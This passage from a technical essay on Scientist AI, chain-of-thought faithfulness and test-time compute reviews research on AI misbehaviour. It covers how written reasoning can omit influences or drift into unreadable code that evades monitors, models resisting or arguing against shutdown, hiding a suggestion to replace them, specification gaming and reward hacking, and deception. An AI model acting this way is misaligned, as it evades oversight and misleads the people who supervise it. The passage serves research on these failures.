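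The influence grows if the Explainer can choose among many sets of statements. If the resulting forecasts have a mean of 13.6% and a standard deviation of four percentage points, the lowest of 16 forecasts will be about 6.5% on average. An Explainer that had learned which statements produce low estimates could have the same effect by proposing a single set.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer saves computation and is not an independent source of truth. The probabilities of its statements feed into the final prediction, and training corrects them when they are inconsistent. An argument that sounds plausible but does not support its conclusion should therefore increase the training loss. If a hidden agent influenced the answers and the system could describe it in words, the agent should appear in some of the sampled explanations, where people could find it.

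This works well against false arguments but less well against omissions. In the drug example, each set of probabilities is internally consistent, so the conflict appears only when someone compares the two forecasts. Training will correct it only if it samples both sets of statements, or others that expose the same error.

The 2025 paper discusses omissions in the training of its theory generator, comparing the generator to a visually impaired person looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Patterns in the terrain help, but only visiting every spot would guarantee that none is missed. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that it at least does not overlook an idea people have already had.

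Designers could apply the same idea to the Explainer by requiring a fixed list of possible harms for every safety question. They could also run several separately trained Explainers and compare their forecasts with the direct estimate. If the forecasts differ widely, the system should withhold its answer, in line with the 2026 paper's advice to abstain when the approximation error may be large. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because Explainers trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

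The 2025 paper also calls for coherent explanations, and it measures coherence by the joint probability of an explanation's statements. Alone, this measure favours short and vague explanations. Five independent statements that are each 90% likely have a joint probability of 59%, while "Something may go wrong" is almost certainly true but explains very little. The measure therefore has to be combined with a test of how much the explanation improves the prediction.

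### Do the written steps show how the system reached its answer?

LawZero describes the Explainer as supplying natural-language explanations of the Predictor's raw probabilities. An explanation written after the answer could do that without having affected the answer, but in the averaging procedure the statements do affect it. Anyone can recompute the 13.6% from its parts and see that changing the statement about the liver from false to true raises the forecast from 2% to 60%.

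However, the written record doesn't explain the individual estimates, such as why the Predictor assigned liver damage a 20% probability. The 2025 paper accepts this limit and compares it to a physicist's intuitions about flowing water, which are useful even if the physicist can't put them into words. Its remedy is to let users ask for a further explanation of any step, but each new explanation also rests on estimates from single forward passes.

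Bengio and colleagues (2026) say that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a network to report what it internally represents as true. Some internal representations may have no equivalent in words. The network could also respond to the wording of a statement instead of its meaning. To detect this, they suggest checking whether the probability the network assigns to a statement stays the same when the statement is paraphrased or translated.

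An ordinary chain of thought gives weaker guarantees, because no outside program combines its steps into the answer. Researchers often test its faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects the model's real reasons for its answer, by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, acknowledged the hints 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for the same model and suggests possible reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and its judge accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement. The rate depends heavily on the test, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model. Even at the higher rate, about a quarter of the influenced answers did not mention the hint.

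Written reasoning may not need to be completely faithful to be useful for safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that it is useful if it reveals enough for an overseer to catch serious misbehaviour, and gives two reasons why it might reveal that much. A model may be unable to solve hard tasks without writing down intermediate results, and it may write out its reasoning on easier tasks by habit. The paper cites models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task.

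The first reason is stronger, because a model could drop a habit. But it applies only to tasks too long for the model's unwritten reasoning, and the Astra results show that this limit can change quickly. Even on a hard task, a model could write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations. Hint tests usually involve simple questions, where a model has little need to write anything, so they provide little evidence about hard tasks.

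*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model grade reasoning for legibility (how easy it is to follow) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it includes). This grading takes little enough compute to repeat during training. However, a clear and complete argument could score well on both measures even if the model wrote it to justify an answer it had already chosen. To detect this, researchers can alter the reasoning partway through and see whether the answer changes.

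Hint tests measure only what a model happens to leave out. They don't test whether it can leave something out on purpose, as Astra often did when asked to in OpenAI's evaluations.

### How rewarding outcomes changes the text

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, whatever the model writes in its reasoning. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out, this also makes the text a latent variable, but in a different sense from Hu and colleagues'. Training adjusts the text much as it adjusts the network's activations, according to whether it leads to a reward.

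Suppose a model can reason either in plain English, which leads to the right answer 80% of the time, or in a private shorthand, which always does but is a million times less likely under the original language model. Sampling from the posterior favours English by 800,000 to 1, while training that only maximizes reward favours the shorthand, because the reward doesn't depend on whether people can read the text.

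A penalty for moving away from the original model can keep the reasoning in English. In the formula from the section on scorers, a smaller β gives the reward more weight relative to that model's probabilities. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer and β = 0.1, English is still about 135,000 times as likely as the shorthand. With β = 0.01, the shorthand is 485 times as likely as English. The reasoning can therefore stay readable through moderate training but become unreadable when developers give correct answers more weight.

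Outcome rewards may also make a model's written reasoning more candid. A model rewarded for pleasing people may learn to write reasoning that pleases them too. Rewarding only the final answer removes much of that pressure. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models did, and suggests that rule-based rewards, such as those given for a correct answer, may be the reason.

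Rewarding the reasoning itself can undo this benefit. If training punishes a model for writing about cheating, the model can stop cheating, or it can keep cheating and stop mentioning it. Training the answers to look good may also affect the reasoning indirectly, because a model uses many of the same weights to write both. Penalties for length can remove steps that a monitor needs. If developers publish the reasoning, they might also train the model to leave out anything that would embarrass them.

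These effects matter for a Scientist AI too, even with consequence-invariant training. If designers trained its explanations only to make the final probability more accurate on existing data, the text could still drift into a code that only the network could decode. In the 2026 design, the Predictor also has to estimate whether each statement is true, and those estimates must agree with the evidence and with related statements. A code that gave ordinary sentences new meanings should break that agreement, if training tests enough of the connections between statements.

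## How much test-time compute improves results

Limiting an inference network to one pass gives up any accuracy that extra steps would have added. Researchers can measure part of that loss by varying only how much a trained model reasons. The first results, from 2024, showed large gains. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's chart for its model o1 showed accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computation per answer. Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). On such a curve, each doubling adds the same number of percentage points, which for o1 was about nine.

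### One model at several effort settings

Many developers now let users choose how much a model reasons. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2026, changing only this setting. The table gives percent accuracy for two OpenAI models. Luna is the cheaper of the two.

| Test | Model | No hidden reasoning | Low | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
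| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 25 | 76 | 95 | 97 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 64 | 82 | 89 | 90 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 82 | 91 | 92 | 93 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 39 | 49 | 63 | 71 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66 | 76 | 85 | 82 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected (software repairs) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 41 | 48 | 52 | 57 |
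| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 59 | 61 | 59 |

On mathematics and science, most of the gain came from the first small amount of reasoning. Sol gained 41 points on the AIME between no hidden reasoning and low effort, and only three more at higher effort levels.

The first column understates how much accuracy falls when a model truly answers in a single pass, because a model without hidden reasoning can still write out its working in the visible answer. That may be why Claude Sonnet 5 did better on the AIME with hidden reasoning switched off (80%) than at low effort (72%). *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 on logic problems that it had to answer immediately. On problems using "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance or zero as the problems grew. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, stayed nearly perfect.

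The software results need more caution. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's success rate rose from 61% at low effort to 77% at the highest. But the project files included a history that could contain the official fix, and Sol read that fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 59% of tasks at both settings. Much of the apparent benefit of reasoning probably came from looking up the answer, although a test with only 44 tasks and one run each could miss a real gain of several points.

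### Budgets of millions of tokens

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models from OpenAI and Anthropic use millions of tokens per attempt and submit up to 999 answers. The models learned whether each answer was correct in only one of the two conditions. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from raising a typical budget to a much larger one.

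| Test | Total tokens | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 → 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 |

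The column without feedback is closer to an inference network's situation, since nobody can tell a forecaster in advance whether it is right. Even those gains are overstated, because the researchers scored each model on the best answer it gave at any point. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

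Larger token budgets matter most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) therefore separates spending more compute on the same task from spending more because the task is larger. People also take longer over larger tasks, so rising compute use does not by itself show that models depend more on extra reasoning.

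### The cost per answer

At the prices Sun and colleagues used, Sol's attempts cost an average of about five cents each on the AIME and three cents on GPQA across all effort settings. Coding agents cost more because they reread a growing record of their work at every step. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest. Across all models and tests, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks where the setting didn't change the result.

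Models could not reliably predict how much effort a task needed, and letting them choose from the task description gave no consistent advantage over assigning effort at random. A better policy was to start at the lowest reasoning setting and retry at the highest only if an outside check found the answer wrong. This was at least as accurate as always using the highest setting and cut the median cost by 25% on the AIME and 42% on GPQA. The policy works for a program with tests, but not for a forecast, because no one can check a forecast until the event.

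### Longer reasoning, more samples and better training

Comparing a reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from mixes the effect of longer reasoning with the effect of extra training. The philosopher Toby Ord separated the two on MATH level 5, which consists of hard competition problems. Reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points to accuracy at an equal number of tokens, and chains of thought up to 30 times as long added another 28. By this estimate, length accounts for about four fifths of the gain. The two effects are not independent, however, because the same training taught the model to use the longer chains.

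Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* likewise finds that the split depends on how long the model is allowed to think. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it.

More samples help if there is a way to identify the correct one. McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten attempts instead of using it all on one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance that at least one attempt succeeded rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

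The gain from running a model several times can disappear without a reliable way to choose among the results. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organizing scattered information, ran GPT-5.6 Terra three times per task. Using the reference answer to pick the best run raised the score by 4.5 points. Combining the runs by consensus lowered the score by 0.2 points, and majority vote raised it by 0.5, though both used three times the compute.

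On long tasks, extra samples are also a poor substitute for longer reasoning. Sun and colleagues analysed 113 long software tasks, allowing one retry after a failure. With both attempts at low effort, Sol solved 60% of the tasks at an average cost of $1.69 per task. Making the second attempt at high effort raised the share solved to 77% and the average cost to $3.80.

### What a base model can already solve

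Reinforcement learning could teach a model new ways to reason, or it could make the model use good reasoning that it already produced occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample solves a problem with probability p, then:

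pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average accuracy has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@100 has fallen from 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models beat their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when each had one attempt, but lost when each had many. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's reasoning, which suggests it could already produce that reasoning. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved in one set. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning.

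In these experiments, reinforcement learning worked much like amortized inference. It moved a search over many samples into training, so one sample was usually enough. But the amortization was incomplete. The trained models' single-sample accuracy was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

Several replies dispute that reinforcement learning can do no more than this. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a base model solved none of a family of programming puzzles, even with 128 attempts, but solved all of them after training in stages. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) found mazes that a base model never solved in 512 attempts but a trained model sometimes did. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall in pass@256 to continued training on problems the model can already solve, which hides real gains on others.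 *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts losses mainly on problems the base model rarely solves, because training can settle on a wrong approach before sampling a correct one.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. The chance of completing a chain of reasoning is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that is right 80% of the time at each of 50 steps completes the chain about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy at each step to 95%, it completes the chain about once in 13 attempts. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it would almost never have solved in 256 samples before.

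### Better sampling without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefit of reinforcement learning from a base model without training it or using a scorer. They sampled texts in proportion to p^α, where p is the model's probability for the whole text. They set α to 4, so a text twice as probable as another would appear 16 times as often. They approximated this with Markov chain sampling much like Faria and Smith's.

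Lowering the model's temperature is simpler than sharpening whole texts, but it sharpens each word without accounting for what follows. Suppose opening word A has a probability of 0.4 and one possible continuation, while opening word B has a probability of 0.6, split equally among three continuations. Raising probabilities to the power α = 2 gives A a 57% chance of being chosen when applied to whole texts, but only 31% when applied to each word. The table shows percent accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

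| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 27.8 | 32.9 |
| Lower temperature | 69.0 | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Sampling from p^α | 74.8 | 38.9 | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 39.9 | 53.7 |

Sampling from p^α performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning, but most of the gain needed no extra computation. On MATH500, lowering the temperature provided 19 of the 25 points gained, and the other six required nearly nine times as many tokens.

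*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) explains the resemblance to reinforcement learning. In the earlier formula p × exp(r/β), setting the reward r to log p gives p^(1 + 1/β), so α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. The paper also derives a way to train the model to produce this distribution directly. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) keeps the gains without training and cuts the delay more than tenfold. However, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that existing samplers fail to sample from their target distribution, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from p^α itself.

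### When more reasoning does not help

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) limited two 32-billion-parameter models to between 500 and 16,000 tokens on AIME problems. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then declined. Ballon (2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini was less accurate when its chains of thought were longer, even among questions of similar difficulty. This correlation doesn't prove that length causes errors, since a model may keep writing when it can't solve a problem.

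Models still fail to solve some problems even when they generate much longer outputs. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 84% on the easiest logic puzzles to 6% on the hardest, although the models tested wrote several times as much on the hard ones.

The models' limited knowledge may constrain performance on HealthBench, but McFadyen and colleagues could not rule out problems with the automated grading or the test setup. AISI concludes that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak.

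### Forecasts, calibration and abstention

The tests above grade answers by correctness or quality, so they provide little evidence about whether longer reasoning would improve an inference network's probabilities. Forecasting contests grade probabilities, but the competing systems usually differ in their models, their access to news, and how long they reason. A direct test would run one model at several effort settings on the same unresolved questions, with the same news, and score its forecasts once the questions resolve.

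More computation can remove only part of a forecast's error. In the lawn example, the probability of rain is about 45%, but a network might output 30% after little computation. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. Unlimited computation would lower the expected score from 0.272 for the 30% forecast to 0.248 for the exact posterior, an improvement of only about 9%, because the rest of the error comes from missing data. Forecasts that require long calculations could gain more.

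Methods that raise accuracy can also damage calibration. Suppose a network correctly gives an event a probability of 60%. Sharpening its yes-or-no answers with α = 4 raises that probability to 84%, which adds 0.16 nats to the expected log loss even though the most likely answer is unchanged. Majority voting has a similar effect. If each sample is "yes" 60% of the time, a vote among 101 samples returns "yes" about 98% of the time. The share of "yes" answers is more useful as a forecast than the majority answer.

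*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with false premises, missing information or unknown answers. Training models to reason reduced their ability to abstain from answering by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often represent internally that a problem is unsolvable but answer it anyway.

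The 24% figure reflects how developers trained these models and is not evidence that extra computation itself causes overconfidence. A model rewarded only for correct answers gains nothing by abstaining. Training an inference network on log loss penalizes confident guesses on unanswerable questions, but only if the training data includes such questions. Designers would also have to check the network's calibration again after adding a reasoning stage.

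### Replacing test-time compute with training

A larger network can reach the same accuracy with less reasoning. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares two models that differ tenfold in training compute. To reach the same GPQA score, the smaller one needs 1.6 million tokens and the larger one 111,000, about 14 times fewer. If designers split the extra training compute evenly between a larger network and more data, each token takes about three times as much computation, so the larger model uses about 4.5 times less computation per answer. This trade has limits because scaling up either training or reasoning alone brings diminishing returns.

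Models are also getting better at answering in a single pass. On GPQA, GPT-6 Astra without written steps matches the high-effort score of GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model of the previous generation. On competition mathematics, Astra used this way scores well below Terra and Sol, which exceed 90% on the AIME at high effort. A designer who does without written reasoning may be only about one generation behind on science questions, but further behind on problems with many dependent steps.

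The cost of reaching a given level of capability is also falling, by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year according to Epoch AI's estimate. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December.

Another option is distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, usually by having a small model learn from a stronger model's written reasoning. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of samples. But it still had to write long chains of thought, and Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than expected from their benchmark scores.

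Distilling the reasoning into a single pass is harder. In the Coconut experiments, GPT-2 solved less than half as many problems when trained to answer directly as when trained with written steps. If standard conjectures hold, the results on fixed depth imply that no amount of training to answer directly would work for problems of every length.

Designers of an inference network could run the slow procedure on many questions and train the network to output the resulting probabilities immediately. If the slow procedure takes 1,000 passes per question and training needs a million labelled questions, preparing the labels takes a billion passes. Not counting the compute used for training, the fast network would save that many passes after about a million further questions. It would copy any errors in the slow procedure and add its own on unfamiliar questions.

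The chess network Leela learned from records of tree searches. It plays strongly in one pass, partly by looking ahead within that pass, but it still misses some sacrifices that the search finds. Distillation can therefore recover some of the accuracy lost under a fixed compute budget, but it may do so by teaching the network to search internally, where no one can read the steps.

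## Whether longer reasoning makes behaviour more goal-directed

If extra reasoning lets a model pursue an aim of its own, its behaviour should shift in a consistent direction as the reasoning gets longer. Researchers have looked for such shifts by varying how long a language model reasons, and by comparing reasoning models with the models they were trained from.

### Distraction and self-preservation

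Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning makes models perform worse. In some runs they asked for a set amount of reasoning. In others they let the model choose how much to reason, sampled five answers per question and ranked them by length.

In the simplest task, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, then reads irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and must say how many fruits the person has. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 70% to 30% when the question contained five distractions and the model chose how long to reason. The distractions affected OpenAI's models less, but when a trivial question resembled a famous paradox, these models tended to apply the paradox's complicated solution.

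Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated at 0.73 with the true grades, but Claude Opus 4 relied more on sleep and stress when it reasoned for longer. Adding examples with known grades largely corrected this. In their longest answers to logic puzzles, models often tried every possible arrangement and second-guessed deductions they had made.

These failures look like distraction and excessive doubt, not the pursuit of a goal. The results on shutdown are more worrying. One set of questions includes whether the model minds being unplugged because a better assistant exists. With more reasoning, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek-R1.

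Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 usually denied having any preference. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop, while questioning whether that reluctance was real or simulated. Of 15 sets of safety questions, Gema and colleagues focused on the one about shutdown because its trends were the clearest. Most of the others showed flat or noisy results. The questions measure what a model writes about shutdown, which may differ from what it would do to prevent it.

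### Consistent errors and random errors

A model that pursues the wrong goal should make errors that point the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by asking models the same question at least 30 times and splitting the error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of the answers around their average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance.

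Suppose a programming agent always passes one of two tests and always fails the other. Its average score is 50%, and all of its error is bias, so its error-incoherence is zero. A second agent passes each test half the time, at random. It also averages 50%, but half of its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is 50%.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and the safety questions about shutdown. On questions that took more reasoning, a larger share of the error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split each question's answers at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially less consistent.

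Raising the reasoning budget had a much weaker effect in the opposite direction, slightly reducing error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. When answers run longer without a larger budget, the extra length may therefore be a sign of indecision rather than its cause.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a further explanation for the result on natural length. A long argument can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model writes it. The variance would then reflect the questions more than the models.

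Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through something like industrial accidents than through consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that their measure of incoherence reveals little about goals. A highly capable model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as very incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

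The objection matters for a guardrail. Suppose its risk estimates are two percentage points too low on average, with a standard deviation of ten points. Variance then makes up 96% of the mean squared error, but over 1,000 answers the scatter largely cancels out and the two-point underestimate remains.

Averaging also changes the share of error that comes from variance. In a test with o4-mini, averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. If variance starts at 94% of the error, averaging 32 answers reduces it to about a third of the remaining error. A system like Scientist AI, which averages over many explanations, would therefore remove most of its random errors but keep the consistent ones.

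### Gaming the rules of a task

The tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* had clear right answers, but Hägele and colleagues expect consistent errors to matter more where the training objective is flawed. A related problem is specification gaming, in which a model gets a high score by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues demonstrated it in reasoning models with a single chess task.

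*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings. In one, a model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty and the checking program looks only at the format, so the model can invent a summary. In another, the model sorts a user's email and can hide a colleague's suggestion to replace the model with a better assistant. To see whether the model is protecting itself, the researchers compare how often it hides this suggestion with how often it hides the same suggestion about a different assistant.

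Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the rate of gaming in all four open models tested, by 32% to 170% relative to their earlier versions. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the emphasis on mathematics and code in the training data. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the earlier versions had more trouble getting far enough in the complicated tasks to cheat.

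Changing only the reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed the rules more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models' gaming rates were highest, or tied for highest, with no reasoning. The evidence that reward training encourages gaming is therefore stronger than the evidence that longer reasoning does.

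Long agent runs show a clearer trend. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between coding agents' measured scores and their real performance widened as they took more steps. This does not require a hidden goal, because an agent that keeps revising its work to raise a flawed score will tend to find the flaws, as best-of-N does. More capable models do not always cheat more. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in cheating over time, and less cheating among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, though the cheating may have moved to harder tasks.

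### More reasoning and less deception

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found the opposite effect. They gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a drawback, such as losing a raise by admitting that a teammate did the work. The models either answered immediately or first reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. The models recommended honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, and generally became more honest the longer they reasoned.

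Most of these models were not specially trained to reason, so the result is less likely to come from rewards for reasoning. Yuan and colleagues suggest that dishonest answers are less stable than honest ones. Rewording the question, sampling again or adding noise to the activations changed dishonest answers to honest ones much more often than the reverse. Reasoning may disturb an answer in a similar way. The study measures what a model recommends to someone else, and a model could still deceive on its own behalf.

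Longer reasoning can also weaken a goal given in the prompt. In a preliminary experiment in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), an instruction to pursue profit shifted o4-mini's decisions by about 20 percentage points at low and default effort, but by only 3 points at high effort. Models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment resisted it at every effort level. Each condition had ten trials, so the size of the change is uncertain.

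### Direct measures of goal-directedness

A capable model may reach a goal with little effort, while a weaker one fails after using all its ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

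In one task, a model is asked to measure blocks with a noisy instrument and then build the tallest tower it can from two of them. With four blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair averages 17 cm. Suppose a separate test shows that a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 15.9 cm. It has achieved 0.9 cm of the 1.8 cm it could have gained over a random pair, so its goal-directedness is 50%.

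Most models scored below 100% on goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Urging a model to try hard helped only somewhat. The ranking of models was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a real property.

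Everitt and colleagues also tested reasoning models, but these often made up the results of their own actions, so the study does not show how reasoning affects goal-directedness. The study also covers only goals given in the prompt. A model with a strong objective of its own might score low because it put its effort into that objective instead.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, had to cross a grid to a goal square. When a door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first. With no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A model can therefore move consistently towards a key because of an association between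 keys and progress, without any plan to use it.

They also trained probes on the model's activations before and after it reasoned about a move. The activations held more information about the layout and later moves before the reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. In this small test, reasoning seems to have turned a longer plan into an immediate choice rather than extending the plan.

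### Other explanations for apparent goals

Rewarding a reasoning model for results can teach it to cheat even if it reasons briefly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested models on programming problems after each stage of training. On one set of hard problems, up to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests after reinforcement learning were cheats. A fair test of reasoning length therefore has to keep the trained weights fixed and change only the reasoning budget.

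*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), however, found that changing the effort setting altered the length of reasoning only modestly, especially on tasks that needed little of it. The setting acts more like an upper limit. A study that finds no difference between low and high effort may therefore have compared chains of thought of nearly the same length.

Imitation could explain much of what models write about shutdown. Human text is full of people and fictional machines that want to survive, and longer reasoning gives a model more room to draw on it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on short replies that treated its continued operation as valuable. The model then argued against shutdown in conversations of up to eight turns, citing lost context and unfinished work. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*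 (2025) found that extended prompts alone increased self-preserving language in 10 of 12 models. Imitation could still be harmful, since an agent that copies a character resisting shutdown may really resist it, but the cause would be different from a search for ways to survive.

The prompt may also leave only one way to achieve the goal it sets. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two prominent studies of self-preservation and rates their evidence as weakly positive. In one of them, which tested 16 models, a harmful action was the only option that preserved the model's assigned goal, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given. Neither study tested subtler behaviour, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources over a long period.

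Researchers also cannot simply read the motive from the chain of thought. Yuan and colleagues showed another model the reasoning up to just before the decision and asked it to predict the outcome. It recognized about 97% of the cases that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception, no better than chance. Many chains of thought set out both sides evenly and gave no sign of why the model then chose to deceive.

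A stronger test is to change the reasoning and observe the effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studied models that put protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing the physical consequences of two actions. Inserting reasoning about that priority made models more likely to put protection first, while raising the effort level made this less likely in several models but not all. The content of the reasoning therefore affected the choice, but more reasoning did not necessarily include more of that content.

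### An experiment on a network trained only to predict

A better experiment would remove these confounds from the start by training an inference network only to predict, with consequence-invariant training, and letting it use between 1 and 64 passes per question in both training and testing. Researchers would then check whether its errors lean in a direction that could serve some objective, and whether the lean grows with the number of passes allowed.

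Questions whose answers could advance such an objective need matched controls. For example, the network could forecast whether doubling its own computing power would reduce its errors, then make the same forecast for an unrelated program. A network biased towards gaining resources would overestimate the benefit only in its own case. The table shows how researchers could interpret the results.

| Average error where there is a stake | Average error on matched questions | Most likely reading |
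|---|---|---|
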